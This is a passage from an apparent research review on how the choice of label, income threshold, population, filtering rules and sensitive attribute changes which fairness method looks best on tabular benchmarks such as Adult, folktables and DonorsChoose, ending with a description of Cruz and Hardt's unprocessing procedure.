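Researchers who develop fairness methods can reply that they never promised to improve a decision. For example, a survey of incomes is as good as a lender's records for testing whether exponentiated gradient keeps a gap within its tolerance, because the test concerns only the numbers in a table.

This is a good defence of a limited claim. An experiment on Adult can show whether a gap that was within tolerance on the training rows stays within tolerance on new rows, how much the constraint reduces accuracy in predicting the label, and how long the method takes to run. If a method can't keep the gap within tolerance on new rows from Adult, a bank has reason to doubt that it will do so on loan applications.

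The defence doesn't cover claims about the people a decision would affect. Guerdan and colleagues stress that good performance on a proxy isn't enough to show that a model validly predicts the real target. The same goes for fairness, since equal recall for patients with high costs doesn't guarantee equal recall for patients who are very ill. The defence also doesn't cover the size of the trade-off between accuracy and fairness, because the worked example gives the same loss of precision whether the constraint rescues more projects or fewer.

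Researchers don't always stick to the limited claim either. While reviewing papers for leading conferences, one member of Bao and colleagues' team found several that treated a "high-risk" prediction as the outcome a defendant would prefer, only because it was the positive label in the dataset. Equal opportunity in those experiments therefore meant an equal chance of being labeled high-risk.

If the label's meaning doesn't matter, it is also less clear why the data should be real. Bao and colleagues suggest that reviewers encourage well-designed simulations when a paper uses COMPAS only because people expect a real dataset. In a simulation, the researcher can specify what would happen to each person with and without help, and count how many people a method rescues. But Guerdan and colleagues warn that researchers often design artificial data around the problem their method addresses, which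 can make the method look better than it would perform in practice.

Guerdan and colleagues also describe a thought experiment, the "oracle test", that helps to separate the two kinds of claim. The test is to imagine a model that predicts the label perfectly and consider what could still go wrong. If the claim is only that the model satisfies equal opportunity on that label, nothing can go wrong, because its recall is 100% in every group. But a lender with a perfect model of Adult would know who earned more than $50,000, not who would repay a loan. An adviser at DonorsChoose with a perfect model would know which projects were going to fail, but would still have to work out which of those failures she could prevent.

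## How does the choice of prediction task change which method looks best?

Even a researcher who only wants to test a fairness method on tabular data has to choose what the model will predict, and for whom. Small changes to either choice can alter how much accuracy the same method appears to lose, and a few change which method performs best. Researchers can't see much of this variation in Adult, because it fixes the income threshold at $50,000 and doesn't record which state people live in.

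### Moving the income threshold

Ding and colleagues reconstructed Adult with each person's income in dollars, which let them repeat the standard experiment at income thresholds from $6,000 to $70,000. At each threshold, they trained boosted trees on 32,094 people and tested them on another 13,755. They applied learning fair representations, exponentiated gradient and group-specific thresholds, each aiming for demographic parity, and measured accuracy, the gap in selection rates and the gap in recall.

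Achieving demographic parity cost much more accuracy near $25,000 than near $50,000. With exponentiated gradient, the recall gap also grew steadily as the income threshold rose, so a model that met one fairness condition moved further and further from the other. At the highest thresholds, so few people had the positive label that the confidence intervals for the recall gap became too wide for a meaningful comparison of methods. The results were very similar when Ding and colleagues set exponentiated gradient and group-specific thresholds to aim for equal opportunity instead. (They left out learning fair representations, which doesn't target that condition.)

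Base rates can explain all three patterns. Suppose that men's and women's incomes each follow a lognormal curve, a common approximation, with the same spread. The curves below match the shares of men and women in Adult who earn more than $50,000, and give an overall median close to the actual $26,000. Only the $50,000 row contains actual shares.

| Income threshold | Men above | Women above | Difference | Ratio | Least accuracy lost to demographic parity |
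|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 92% | 75% | 17 points | 1.2 | 5.6 points |
| $25,000 | 62% | 34% | 28 points | 1.8 | 9.3 points |
| $50,000 | 30.4% | 10.9% | 19.5 points | 2.8 | 6.5 points |
| $70,000 | 18% | 5% | 13 points | 3.5 | 4.3 points |

The last column assumes a model that starts out predicting every label correctly. To select men and women at the same rate, it has to make some errors, and it makes the fewest by selecting extra women, because they are the smaller group. Its error rate is then the difference in base rates multiplied by women's share of the dataset, which is about a third. The difference in base rates is largest when the threshold is near the middle of the income distribution and shrinks towards both ends, where nearly everyone or nearly no one is above the threshold. A real model starts with some errors, so its losses in accuracy will differ but should follow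 a similar pattern.

The recall gap depends more on the ratio of the base rates, because for any group:

recall = selection rate × precision / base rate

When demographic parity makes selection rates equal, recall can be equal only if the groups' precision has the same ratio as their base rates. The model would have to be 1.8 times as precise for men as for women at a $25,000 threshold, and 3.5 times as precise at $70,000. The ratio of base rates keeps rising with the threshold even after the difference between them has started to fall, so a higher threshold can both reduce the performance lost to demographic parity and make recall more unequal.

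The same curves imply that a test set of 13,755 people would include about 1,500 women earning more than $25,000 but only about 240 earning more than $70,000. With recall near 50%, the margin of error on women's recall would grow from about 2.5 percentage points at the lower threshold to more than six at the higher one.

### Does the order of the methods change?

Ding and colleagues describe how the gaps and the accuracy losses change with the threshold, but they don't report a threshold at which one method overtakes another. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that the $50,000 threshold understates how much accuracy is lost by making predictions fairer, but much weaker evidence that it makes the wrong method look best.

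A change in the methods' ranking would also be hard to attribute to the threshold alone. Ding and colleagues tuned learning fair representations at the $50,000 threshold, then kept the same settings at every other threshold. If the method did badly at $25,000, retuning it might have fixed the problem.

Other changes to the task do reorder the methods. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) compared ten methods on a newer census task, predicting who has public health insurance. It evaluated both the models' scores and their yes-or-no predictions, and checked for gaps by sex, age and race separately. On yes-or-no predictions, group-specific thresholds kept every group's selection rate within 30% of the overall rate and were right 78.3% of the time, almost as often as a model with no fairness adjustment (78.8%). A method developed by the same researchers, which adds a fairness penalty during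 training, couldn't meet that limit at any strength tested. On scores, the penalty method had an AUC of 0.812, the same as the unadjusted model, while group-specific thresholds fell to 0.680.

Some of that fall occurs because AUC penalizes yes-or-no outputs, but the penalty is fair if someone needs a ranking. The best method in this comparison therefore depends on whether the task requires a score or a yes-or-no answer.

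Defrance and colleagues also found that the ranking of methods changed when they replaced the label. They used records of 856 school students, each labelled with whether the student actually succeeded and whether people who saw some of the student's details guessed that the student would. They trained every model on the guesses, which they assumed to be more biased. Fairer models were less accurate, as usual, when tested on the guesses, but more accurate when tested on the real outcomes. The methods with the best trade-off on the guesses did worse than the others on the real outcomes. The dataset is small and the real outcomes may carry some bias too, but the result is a direct example of a benchmark's label making the wrong methods look best.

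### Five questions about the same population

Ding and colleagues released their replacement tasks in the software package folktables. Each task combines a label with a rule about whom to include. The figures below are for the whole United States in 2018, and "constant guess" means predicting the more common label for everyone.

| Task: predict whether a person... | People included | Constant guess | Logistic regression | Boosted trees |
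|---|---|---|---|---|
| has an income above $50,000 | Over 16, with some work and an income above $100 | 63.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| has public health insurance | Under 65, with an income below $30,000 | 70.2% | 75.6% | 78.5% |
| lived at the same address a year ago | Aged 18 to 35 | 73.6% | 73.7% | 75.7% |
| has a job | Aged 16 to 90 | 56.7% | 74.3% | 78.5% |
| commutes for more than 20 minutes | Over 16 and employed | 56.3% | 57.4% | 65.0% |

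The inclusion rules affect how hard the tasks are. More than 90% of the general population stays at the same address from one year to the next, so Ding and colleagues restricted the mobility task to young adults to make it less predictable.

The table also shows the most accuracy a researcher would have to give up to achieve parity, since a constant guess is always available and has no gap between groups. For boosted trees, switching to a constant guess would lower accuracy by 21.8 points on the employment task but only 2.1 points on the mobility task. A two-point loss on the mobility task therefore erases nearly all of the model's advantage over a constant guess, whereas the same loss on the employment task would be modest.

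Methods can still do worse than the ceiling. In Defrance and colleagues' test on yes-or-no predictions, exponentiated gradient kept selection rates within 10% of the overall rate, but its accuracy was 49.6%, compared with about 70% for always guessing the same answer.

Researchers can combine these tasks into a much broader test than Adult. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) crossed the five labels with three sensitive attributes and eight states to make 120 tests of a new fairness method. They mostly report averages over all 120, which helps prevent one favorable task from deciding the result. But someone with a particular problem would need to know how the methods ranked on the tasks most like it.

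### From one state to another

Changing the population while keeping the label fixed can also alter the results. When Ding and colleagues trained and tested separately in each state on the income task, learning fair representations reduced the gap in selection rates by 10% in some states and by almost nothing in others, such as Hawaii. Group-specific thresholds lowered accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by nearly 5% in others.

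They also compared a single national model with a separate model for each state. The gap here is white people's selection rate minus Black people's, in percentage points.

| Method | National model: accuracy | National model: gap | State models: accuracy | State models: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness method | 81.7% | 17.7 | 82.8% | 16.9 |
| Learning fair representations | 78.7% | 16.6 | 79.4% | 14.0 |
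| Group-specific thresholds | 79.2% | 0.3 | 80.2% | −0.6 |

Separate models were more accurate in every row, and group-specific thresholds beat learning fair representations on both measures, with or without separate models. The small negative gap in the last row shows that parity within each state doesn't guarantee parity across the country, since Black and white people are spread differently among states with different selection rates.

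The comparison may be unfair to the learning fair representations method. Ding and colleagues gave its penalty for differences between groups (A_z in the earlier formula) a weight of 1,000 in the threshold experiment but only 2 on the income task, a value they took from a software tutorial on Adult. The low weight may explain why the national gap shrank by only about one point.

Accuracy and fairness varied substantially and unpredictably from state to state when models were trained in one state and tested in another. Group-specific thresholds that achieved demographic parity in the training state often failed to do so elsewhere. These thresholds are chosen to fit the scores of people in the training state. If one group's scores are higher in the new state and the other's aren't, the same thresholds will select the two groups at different rates.

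In two recent papers, researchers trained models in California and tested them in other states. In *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026), a post-processing method exceeded the target gap in all 11 test states, while the paper's own method stayed closest to the target throughout. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) used the health insurance task, with sex as the sensitive attribute. Three established fairness methods barely differed from an unadjusted model in any of eight states, and the paper's new method had the best recall ratio in every one. Changing the test state didn't change which method did best in either paper, but both winning methods were the researchers' own.

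Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, did find a reversal between two ways of choosing training data. One sample matched California's population in its mix of age, sex and race. The other deliberately included more people with unusual characteristics. The model predicted the logarithm of income rather than whether income exceeded $50,000. They measured unfairness as the largest gap between the distribution of predictions for one group and the distribution for everyone, which is equivalent to checking demographic parity at every possible threshold and reporting the worst result.

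Within California, the miniature sample gave more accurate predictions, with an average squared error of 0.79 against 0.83. The broader sample gave fairer ones, with a gap between white and Native American people of 0.16 against 0.24. Outside California, the broader sample was also more accurate in 41 of 50 places (the other 49 states and Puerto Rico), or 43 when the researchers restored the $50,000 threshold. Anyone who tested only in California would have seen a trade-off between accuracy and fairness that mostly disappeared elsewhere.

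### From one year to another

Time made less difference than place. Ding and colleagues trained models on national data from 2014 and tested them on each year up to 2018. Accuracy on the income task fell slightly, but the gaps in selection rates hardly changed, with or without a fairness method. One likely reason is that populations differ less between years than between places. *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* (2023) found this pattern when it measured the distance between folktables datasets from 2015 to 2021.

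Over longer periods, a fixed income threshold can become a different prediction task. Ding and colleagues compared boosted trees on their 1994 reconstruction and on the 2018 income task, and found that the gap in recall between white and Black people had grown from 11.5 to 14.8 points. They argue from this that newer and larger datasets don't automatically reduce disparities. That may be true, but about 63% of the people in the 2018 data had incomes of $50,000 or less, compared with 76% in Adult, so part of the change in the gap may come from the threshold's lower position in the income distribution.

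### Who counts as a valid case?

Filtering rules get less attention than thresholds but can matter as much. In *Smallset Timelines*, Lucchesi, Kuhnert and colleagues (2022) prepared 2015 income data from California, Connecticut and Utah in four ways. The first version used the usual folktables rules and a $50,000 threshold, and the second replaced $50,000 with the median income in each state's sample. For the other two, they dropped the requirements to have worked and to have earned more than $100, reasoning that people without work or with losses are also valid cases. One of these kept the earlier median as its threshold, and the other used the new, lower median.

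| State | People under the usual rules | Median | People under the looser rules | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 187,475 | $36,000 | 299,619 | $22,500 |
| Connecticut | 19,398 | $45,000 | 29,232 | $30,200 |
| Utah | 14,868 | $31,100 | 21,235 | $23,500 |

In California, 43.8% of women had incomes above $36,000 under the usual inclusion rules, but only 29.4% did under the looser ones. The looser rules added about 65,500 women, and the percentages imply that about one in ten of them had incomes that high. Two papers could therefore both report predicting incomes above $36,000 in California in 2015 and still have very different base rates.

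Lucchesi and colleagues trained a logistic regression on each version and compared men with women. The gap in selection rates differed significantly across the four versions in California, but not in Connecticut or Utah. The gap in recall differed significantly in Utah when the threshold was $50,000, and varied much less in Connecticut. No single correction would therefore make results from differently filtered datasets comparable. These results show that filtering can change the size of the gap a fairness method has to reduce, but not whether it changes which method works best, because Lucchesi and colleagues didn't test any fairness methods.

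### Rebuilding the target

Some researchers replace the two-way income label. *FedCF* (2025) divides the folktables income data into four brackets. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* splits Adult into three classes: people with incomes above $50,000 (24.8% of the complete rows), and people at or below $50,000 with more education (36.1%) or less (39.1%). The education cutoff is roughly the end of high school. The researchers removed income and education from the features because they define the classes, then trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

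They then reduced the three classes to yes-or-no questions, as most fairness measures require. They trained a new model for each question and measured the difference between men's and women's selection rates.

| Question | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|
| Low income and less education, or not? | 2.4 points |
| Low income and more education, or not? | 34.5 points |
| High income, or not? | 26.1 points |

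The people and the type of model are the same in each row, yet the difference by sex appears close to zero for one question and very large for another. The predictions of the original three-class model help explain why. The model puts everyone in one of three classes, so if it places women in one class less often than men, it must place them in another more often. It placed women in the high-income class less often than men, by 27.4 points, and in the class with low income and less education less often, by 4.9 points. It therefore placed them in the class with low income and more education more often, by 32.3 points.

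The researchers conclude that yes-or-no questions usually understate unfairness. For demographic parity, this partly follows from their definition, because they score the three-class model by the class with the largest gap, so the gap for any single class can't be larger. Differences in accuracy sometimes went the other way. The three-class model's accuracy differed by 3.7 points between men and women, but by 12.5 points when the researchers reduced its predictions to high income or not.

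## How does the choice of sensitive attribute change which method looks best?

On Adult, researchers usually compare men with women, or white people with everyone else. Switching between these comparisons changes how large the gap between groups is, how many people are in the smaller group, and how easily a model can guess who belongs to which group, even though the people, features and label stay the same.

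### Adult by sex and by race

The first three rows of this table use Barach's figures for the full dataset, and the rest follow from them.

| | Sex | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller group | Women, 33.2% | Non-white people, 14.5% |
| Larger group's base rate | 30.4% | 25.4% |
| Smaller group's base rate | 10.9% | 15.3% |
| Difference | 19.5 points | 10.1 points |
| Ratio | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Least accuracy lost to demographic parity | 6.5 points | 1.5 points |
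| Smaller group's high earners in a 20% test set | about 350 | about 220 |

As with the income thresholds, the accuracy row assumes a model that starts out perfect. Such a model must make more than four times as many errors to reach parity by sex as to reach parity by race. A method that gives up more accuracy than necessary can therefore look harmless when the sensitive attribute is race, where there is little accuracy to lose, but harmful when it is sex.

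Under demographic parity, two groups have equal recall only if the ratio of their precisions matches the ratio of their base rates. Precision would have to be 2.8 times as high for men as for women, but only 1.7 times as high for white people as for non-white people. Methods that aim for demographic parity should therefore produce a wider recall gap by sex than by race.

Results are noisier for race than for sex because so few non-white people in the test set have high incomes. When recall is near 50%, its margin of error on one split is about 6.6 percentage points for non-white people and 5.2 for women.

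Adult's other columns also predict sex much better than they predict race. The relationship column has separate values for husbands and wives, so a model can infer the sex of most married people even if the researcher deletes the sex column. Working hours also help predict sex. Le Quy and colleagues found about seven times as many men as women working more than 40 hours a week. No column predicts race as well as the relationship column predicts sex, although native country helps for some people.

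The choice of sensitive attribute matters most for methods designed to hide group membership, such as learning fair representations. To hide sex, these methods have to remove some of the information about marital status and working hours, which also helps predict income. Group-specific thresholds avoid this problem because they use the recorded attribute directly and don't change the features.

### The same methods on both attributes

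*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* treats Adult by sex and Adult by race as separate tasks, runs eight conventional fairness methods on each, and averages the results over four kinds of model and three random splits. The gaps below are in percentage points, and the last two columns average the gaps in recall and false positive rate.

| Method | Selection rate: sex | Selection rate: race | Recall: sex | Recall: race | Average: sex | Average: race |
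|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness method | 18.1 | 9.8 | 9.6 | 7.7 | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| Reject option classification | **3.6** | 4.1 | 15.7 | 7.3 | 11.8 | 4.8 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 4.8 | **2.1** | 21.8 | 10.7 | 11.7 | 6.2 |
| MAAT | 10.2 | 6.2 | 6.0 | **2.1** | 4.3 | **1.7** |
| Equalized odds post-processing | 10.5 | 6.1 | 3.7 | 4.6 | **2.6** | 2.7 |
| MirrorFair | 13.0 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
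| Correlation Tuning | 13.3 | 5.5 | **2.8** | 4.0 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| LTDD | 13.3 | 5.7 | 12.0 | 9.9 | 8.2 | 6.5 |
| FairMask | 17.6 | 9.2 | 8.4 | 6.0 | 7.9 | 4.7 |

The best method, in bold, changes with the attribute on all three measures. For selection rates, reject option classification is best when the attribute is sex. This post-processing method takes people whose scores are close to the cut-off, selects those from the disadvantaged group and rejects the others. When the attribute is race, the best method is adversarial debiasing, the kind of method that Coston tried on the law school records. For recall, the best method for sex is Correlation Tuning, the pre-processing method that Xiao and colleagues developed, and the best for race is MAAT, which combines a model trained for accuracy with one trained for fairness. The best of eight ways of prompting GPT-4o-mini, a language model, also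 changed with the attribute on every measure.

Some of these wins are weaker than they look. With sex as the sensitive attribute, reject option classification reduced accuracy from 84.9% to 77.6%, only a little better than predicting a low income for everyone. Adversarial debiasing left a selection-rate gap just 1.2 points wider, with 84.1% accuracy. Most people would probably prefer it for both attributes, in which case the best method for selection rates is the same for sex and race. MAAT's lead on recall by race is less than two points, and the study gives no error bars for individual methods. Testing every method on the same people removes some of the noise, but three splits are still very few.

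The order below first place is fairly stable. The rank correlation between the sex and race rankings, which would be 1 if they agreed completely and 0 if they were unrelated, is 0.59 for selection rates, 0.83 for recall and 0.78 for the average measure. On selection rates, where the rankings agree least, Correlation Tuning and LTDD move up from joint sixth by sex to third and fourth by race, while MAAT drops from third to sixth.

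Changing the fairness measure has a much larger effect than changing the sensitive attribute. The correlation between the methods' rankings by selection-rate gap and by recall gap is about −0.45 for both sex and race. The two methods with the smallest selection gaps are among the three with the largest recall gaps by sex, as expected from the base rates. Adversarial debiasing raised the recall gap by sex from 9.6 to 21.8 points, but the gap by race only from 7.7 to 10.7.

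FairMask, which replaces each person's recorded sex or race with a value predicted from the other columns, hardly changed the selection gap for either attribute. If the relationship column makes sex easy to predict, the replacement will usually match the original, which may explain the small change for sex. That explanation wouldn't work for race, but the model may have made little direct use of the race column.

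The underlying model can matter too. *FairRF* runs the same search for accurate and fair models with five kinds of classifier, adjusting each classifier's settings and flipping the sensitive attribute in some training rows. It scores each classifier by hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible results its Pareto frontier covers, so higher is better.

| Classifier | Adult by race | Adult by sex |
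|---|---|---|
| Random forest | **0.124** | 0.230 |
| Single decision tree | 0.119 | 0.232 |
| Support vector machine | 0.112 | 0.244 |
| Logistic regression | 0.108 | **0.245** |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.091 | 0.178 |

On Adult, random forest ranks first and logistic regression fourth when the sensitive attribute is race, and they swap places when it is sex. They differ by about three standard deviations by race but only about one by sex, so random forest's lead by race is the more reliable result. The researchers chose random forest for their method because it scored highest on five of their eight tasks. If they had tested only on Adult by sex, they might well have chosen logistic regression.

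### Does fixing one gap help the other?

Le Quy and colleagues suggest that making a model fair by sex on Adult would also make it fair by race. They cite a direct link from sex to race in their diagram of statistical dependencies between columns, and an earlier experiment that supports the same conclusion. But their diagram for Census-Income, a related table from the same survey, has no such link, and they advise testing both attributes on that dataset. They also simplified Adult's relationship column to "married" or "other" before drawing the diagram, which removed the distinction between husbands and wives. The link is therefore weak grounds for testing only one attribute.

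Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, applied eleven fairness methods to Adult and four other datasets, with four kinds of model and 20 random splits. Reducing unfairness for one attribute increased it for the other in 57.5% of cases on average, and in as many as 88.3%. The increase was large in 29.1% of cases on average. These figures cover all five datasets, so the rates on Adult alone may differ.

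Methods also differ in how much they worsen bias on the attribute they don't target. Xiao and colleagues found that Correlation Tuning, LTDD, FairMask and MirrorFair worsened it by no more than 5%, while Fair-SMOTE and Fair-Generate, which add artificial rows to the training data, worsened it much more. A paper that reports bias only on the targeted attribute could rank Fair-SMOTE or Fair-Generate first without showing its effect on the other attribute.

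Researchers can instead use a method to handle both attributes at once. Chen and colleagues found that this reduced accuracy almost no more than handling one attribute did, but its effect on the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about twice as large. Accuracy can hide such losses on a dataset like Adult, where few people have the positive label.

### Separate attributes or combined groups?

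Checking sex and race separately can miss a gap. Suppose a model selects 50% of white men, 30% of non-white men, 30% of white women and 50% of non-white women, and the four groups are the same size. Its selection rate is then 40% for men, women, white people and non-white people. The model satisfies demographic parity for sex and for race, yet its selection rates for the combined groups differ by up to 20 percentage points.

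Defrance and colleagues compared three ways of forming groups on the census task of predicting public health insurance. The "binary" format has two groups, the "parallel" format uses the worst result from sex, age and race considered separately, and the "intersectional" format compares every combination of the three. For each format, they measured the largest relative distance between any group's rate and the overall rate, using the scores of a model without a fairness method.

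| Format | Gap in selection rates | Gap in recall |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 4.6% | 2.1% |
| Parallel | 17% | 22% |
| Intersectional | 48% | 31% |

The same model therefore looks nearly fair in one format and very unfair in another. The gap between combined groups must be at least as large as the gap for separate attributes, because each broader group's rate is an average of the rates within it. Some of the increase may also be noise from small groups.

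The format also changed which methods met the limits that Defrance and colleagues set on selection rates. Flipping some training labels met all three limits with two groups, while keeping the AUC at the unadjusted model's 0.812, but met none with separate attributes. Learning fair representations failed every limit with two groups and met all three with separate attributes, though its AUC was only 0.630. One of Defrance and colleagues' own penalty methods met every limit in all three formats without losing any AUC.

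The comparison is somewhat uneven. The limits were looser for the finer groupings, which started with larger gaps. Of the ten methods, only the two that Defrance and colleagues had developed could be set to reduce gaps on several attributes separately. The other eight had to be set to a different target and were then evaluated on a test they weren't designed for. The results are useful to someone who needs several attributes covered, but they don't show that the other methods are worse at the task they were built for.

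Methods can also narrow a gap in different ways. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) examined seven methods on 12 tasks, with groups defined by combinations of sensitive attributes. The methods tended to select fewer people from the most privileged group and more from the two least privileged, while the second most privileged group gained about as often as it lost. On Adult, white women and non-white men each belong to one advantaged and one disadvantaged group, so how a method affects them may depend on which attribute the researcher picks.

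Defrance and colleagues compared human guesses with real outcomes on student records, using the student's sex and the parents' education as sensitive attributes. Fairer models matched the real outcomes better, presumably because the guesses underrated some groups and the fairness methods partly corrected for it. But that can only help if the bias in the labels follows the chosen attribute. If people underrated students whose parents had little education but judged boys and girls alike, equalising selection by sex would leave those errors in place and might add new ones. Defrance and colleagues reported a combined pattern, so it doesn't show which attribute was responsible.

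### Who gets left out

Researchers can only judge a method on the groups they include. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* audits 280 uses of 36 tabular datasets in 142 papers and compares them with the characteristics that anti-discrimination and human rights laws protect. None of the datasets recorded religion or political opinion. Three recorded disability or health conditions, but no experiment used them as a sensitive attribute. More datasets recorded wealth or social class, but researchers seldom used this information to compare groups. On Adult, for example, income is usually the label to predict, not a sensitive attribute.

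When the data do include small groups, researchers often remove them. COMPAS has six racial categories, and the audit found 59 papers that gave enough detail to reconstruct how they handled these categories. Of these papers, 38 deleted some groups, 20 merged groups and one used the data as they were. In 53 papers, only two groups remained. Only the paper that used the full data kept Asian or Native American defendants as separate groups.

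Merging groups keeps everyone in the dataset but can hide differences between the groups. Adult's "non-white" group combines Black, Asian and Native American people with everyone recorded as "other". A method could close the gap in selection rates between white and non-white people by selecting more Asian people, while Black people's selection rate stayed the same. Keeping the groups separate would reveal this, but the estimates for the smallest groups would be very uncertain. The audit recommends reporting that uncertainty instead of removing the groups.

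Researchers can define the same sensitive attribute in different ways. For age in Adult, Le Quy and colleagues separate people aged 25 to 60 from everyone younger or older, who make up 22.5% of the dataset. Barach compares people aged 40 or over, who make up 43.8%, with younger people. A 65-year-old is therefore grouped with a 20-year-old under Le Quy and colleagues' definition, but with a 45-year-old under Barach's.

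The audit measured how much such choices matter on Bank Marketing, a dataset showing which customers of a Portuguese bank opened a deposit account after a phone call. Nine papers had prepared it in seven ways. They used two versions of the data, chose age, job or marital status as the sensitive attribute, and split age into groups at different points. The auditors trained 13 ordinary models on each prepared version and ranked them.

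Model rankings by F1 score were similar across versions, with an average correlation of 0.747, but rankings by fairness were almost unrelated, at 0.04. In one run, the second-fairest model in one version was the second least fair in another. The auditors call the fairness measure equalized odds, although the formula in their appendix measures only the recall gap. Rankings by selection rate were more stable, which makes sense because selection rates use everyone in the test set, while recall uses only people with the positive label.

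The instability remained when the auditors replaced the ordinary models with a set of mostly fairness methods. This is the clearest evidence that preparing the same dataset differently can change which method looks fairest. But the seven versions differed in dataset version and age cut-offs as well as sensitive attribute, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the sensitive attribute.

### On DonorsChoose, the attribute belongs to a school

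DonorsChoose is unusual among fairness datasets because researchers normally use it to compare groups by poverty. A project's poverty level describes the school, whereas sex and race in Adult describe the person in each row. Every project from a school gets the same poverty level in a given year, regardless of who wrote the request or which children it would help.

Suppose two schools have 500 pupils each, and 350 (70%) qualify for free or reduced-price lunch at the first and 300 (60%) at the second. The first counts as "highest poverty" and the second as "high". If a researcher compares the highest level with all the others, the second school's 300 qualifying pupils are counted in the better-off group, so the difference between the groups is much smaller than their names imply.

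A model with equal recall across poverty levels can also serve some poor schools better than others. For example, teachers at one large high-poverty school might post 60 projects that will fail, and the model flags 48 of them. Twenty small high-poverty schools might post two failing projects each, and the model flags 12 of those 40. Recall for high-poverty schools is then 60 out of 100, or 60%. If recall is also 60% at better-off schools, the model satisfies equal opportunity, even though it finds 80% of the failing projects at the large school and only 30% at the small ones.

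Poverty level is an attribute of the school, so any column that identifies the school also reveals it. Deleting the poverty column would therefore do little if the model still had the school's ID number or exact location, much as deleting sex does little on Adult while the relationship column remains. But group-specific thresholds are easier to use on DonorsChoose, because the organization already has each school's poverty level and no teacher has to disclose anything personal.

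Researchers could choose other attributes, but the public files support some better than others.

| Attribute | Whom it describes | In the 2014 files? |
|---|---|---|
| School poverty | The school's pupils as a group | Yes, in four levels |
| Teacher's gender | The person making the request | Only by inference from a title such as Mr or Mrs |
| School's racial composition | The school's pupils as a group | No, but researchers can look it up using the school's national ID number |
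| Teacher's race | The person making the request | No |

Inferring gender from titles would misclassify some teachers and leave out those with titles such as "Dr." that don't indicate gender. It would also change what a recall gap measures, from whether a model misses more of the failing projects from some kinds of school to whether it misses more of those posted by men or by women. Two teachers at the same school could be in different groups, so the school's ID and location would identify a teacher's gender less reliably than they identify the school's poverty level. The men's group would probably be small, since most American schoolteachers are women, and its recall would be harder to estimate.

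Racial composition has the same limits as school poverty, because a school's average doesn't describe the pupils in a particular class. Researchers would also need a cut-off, and could use the 50% thresholds for race and for free or reduced-price lunch in DonorsChoose's equity policy. Combining the two gives an intersectional attribute of schools. Researchers can't derive it from the 2014 poverty levels, because the "high" level runs from 40% to 64% and so includes schools on both sides of 50%. They would have to look up both figures for each school, ideally for the year in which the teacher posted the project.

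## Does any fairness method win on every benchmark?

The method with the smallest gap on Adult by sex may not have the smallest gap by race, and changing the label can reorder the methods again. One method could still do well on almost every benchmark, and the results of two large comparisons seem to conflict on this point. *Bias Begins with Data* reports no stable ranking of methods across 136 combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, report that one simple procedure matched or beat every other method they tried, at every level of fairness.

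### 5,440 models without a stable winner

The experiment in *Bias Begins with Data* (October 2025) compares seven fairness methods and an unadjusted logistic regression on FairGround, a collection of 44 datasets. The researchers ran all eight on each of 136 combinations, with five random splits, for a total of 136 × 8 × 5 = 5,440 models. Two of the methods change the training data: learning fair representations, and the disparate impact remover, which adjusts features until their distributions are similar in both groups. Four change the training procedure: adversarial debiasing, a grid search over penalties, GerryFair (which also checks for gaps in subgroups), and a meta-algorithm that trains a classifier under a chosen fairness constraint. The seventh is a post-processing method. Some methods accept only two groups and two outcomes, so the researchers reduced every dataset to that form.

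They then measured how much each method changed four scores relative to the unadjusted model. Two of the scores, F1 and balanced accuracy, measure performance. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of actual negatives that the model classifies correctly. The other two scores are the gaps in selection rate and in recall. Learning fair representations, grid search and adversarial debiasing tended to rank well, but their ranks varied widely and none was consistently best.

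On Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, the disparate impact remover, GerryFair and the post-processing method never came first on either fairness measure. But across the full collection, each of the seven methods had the smallest recall gap on at least one dataset. This is easy to achieve, though, because even a model that makes the same prediction for everyone has no recall gap.

A large share of the changes the methods made were no bigger than 0.01, or one percentage point, although the text doesn't give a percentage for that share. The researchers describe these as cases where popular methods are ineffective, but some may be cases with little to fix. In *FFB*, Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) measured the gaps of ordinary models on 14 datasets before applying any fairness method. The gap in selection rates between men and women was 16.7 points on Adult but only 0.6 on the census employment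 task, so no method could narrow the employment gap by a full point.

Other runs failed. The Learning Fair Representations method sometimes didn't converge, or gave every training row the same label, which left nothing for a classifier to learn. *Where to Intervene?* also reports the method giving every row the same label in some runs on COMPAS. Some FairGround runs also exceeded their time limit, which was up to five hours in the final attempt. A ranking based only on completed runs would overrate a method that often fails.

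The FairGround researchers trained random forests to predict each fairness method's effect from properties of the dataset. How well the other columns predict the sensitive attribute, as the relationship column does for sex on Adult, mattered for every method. The difference in base rates was very important for some methods and negligible for others. Adversarial debiasing depended more on the share of yes-or-no and whole-number columns. These results show which properties help predict a method's effect, but not whether they help or hurt the method. Of the 44 datasets, 21 are versions of four sources (the folktables census data, Bank Marketing, German Credit and COMPAS), so a pattern found here may be weaker on a new dataset.

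### How unprocessing works

Cruz and Hardt had two complaints about earlier comparisons. Researchers often gave competing methods different base models, so a method could win just because it started from a better one. They also tended to hold group-specific thresholds to exact equality while allowing other methods a small gap, which usually costs less accuracy. Unprocessing is their way of putting all the models on the same footing. It works on any model that produces scores, including one that a fairness method has trained:

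1. Train many models, with and without fairness methods.
2. On separate validation data, give each model the group thresholds that make it most accurate, ignoring fairness. This step is the unprocessing, and it reveals how good the model's underlying scores are.
3. Pick the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing.
4. Set that model's thresholds again, now for the highest accuracy possible while the gap between groups stays within a tolerance r. Repeat this for each tolerance, from zero upwards in steps of one percentage point.
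5. On test data that played no part in the earlier steps, compare the resulting curve with all the original models.

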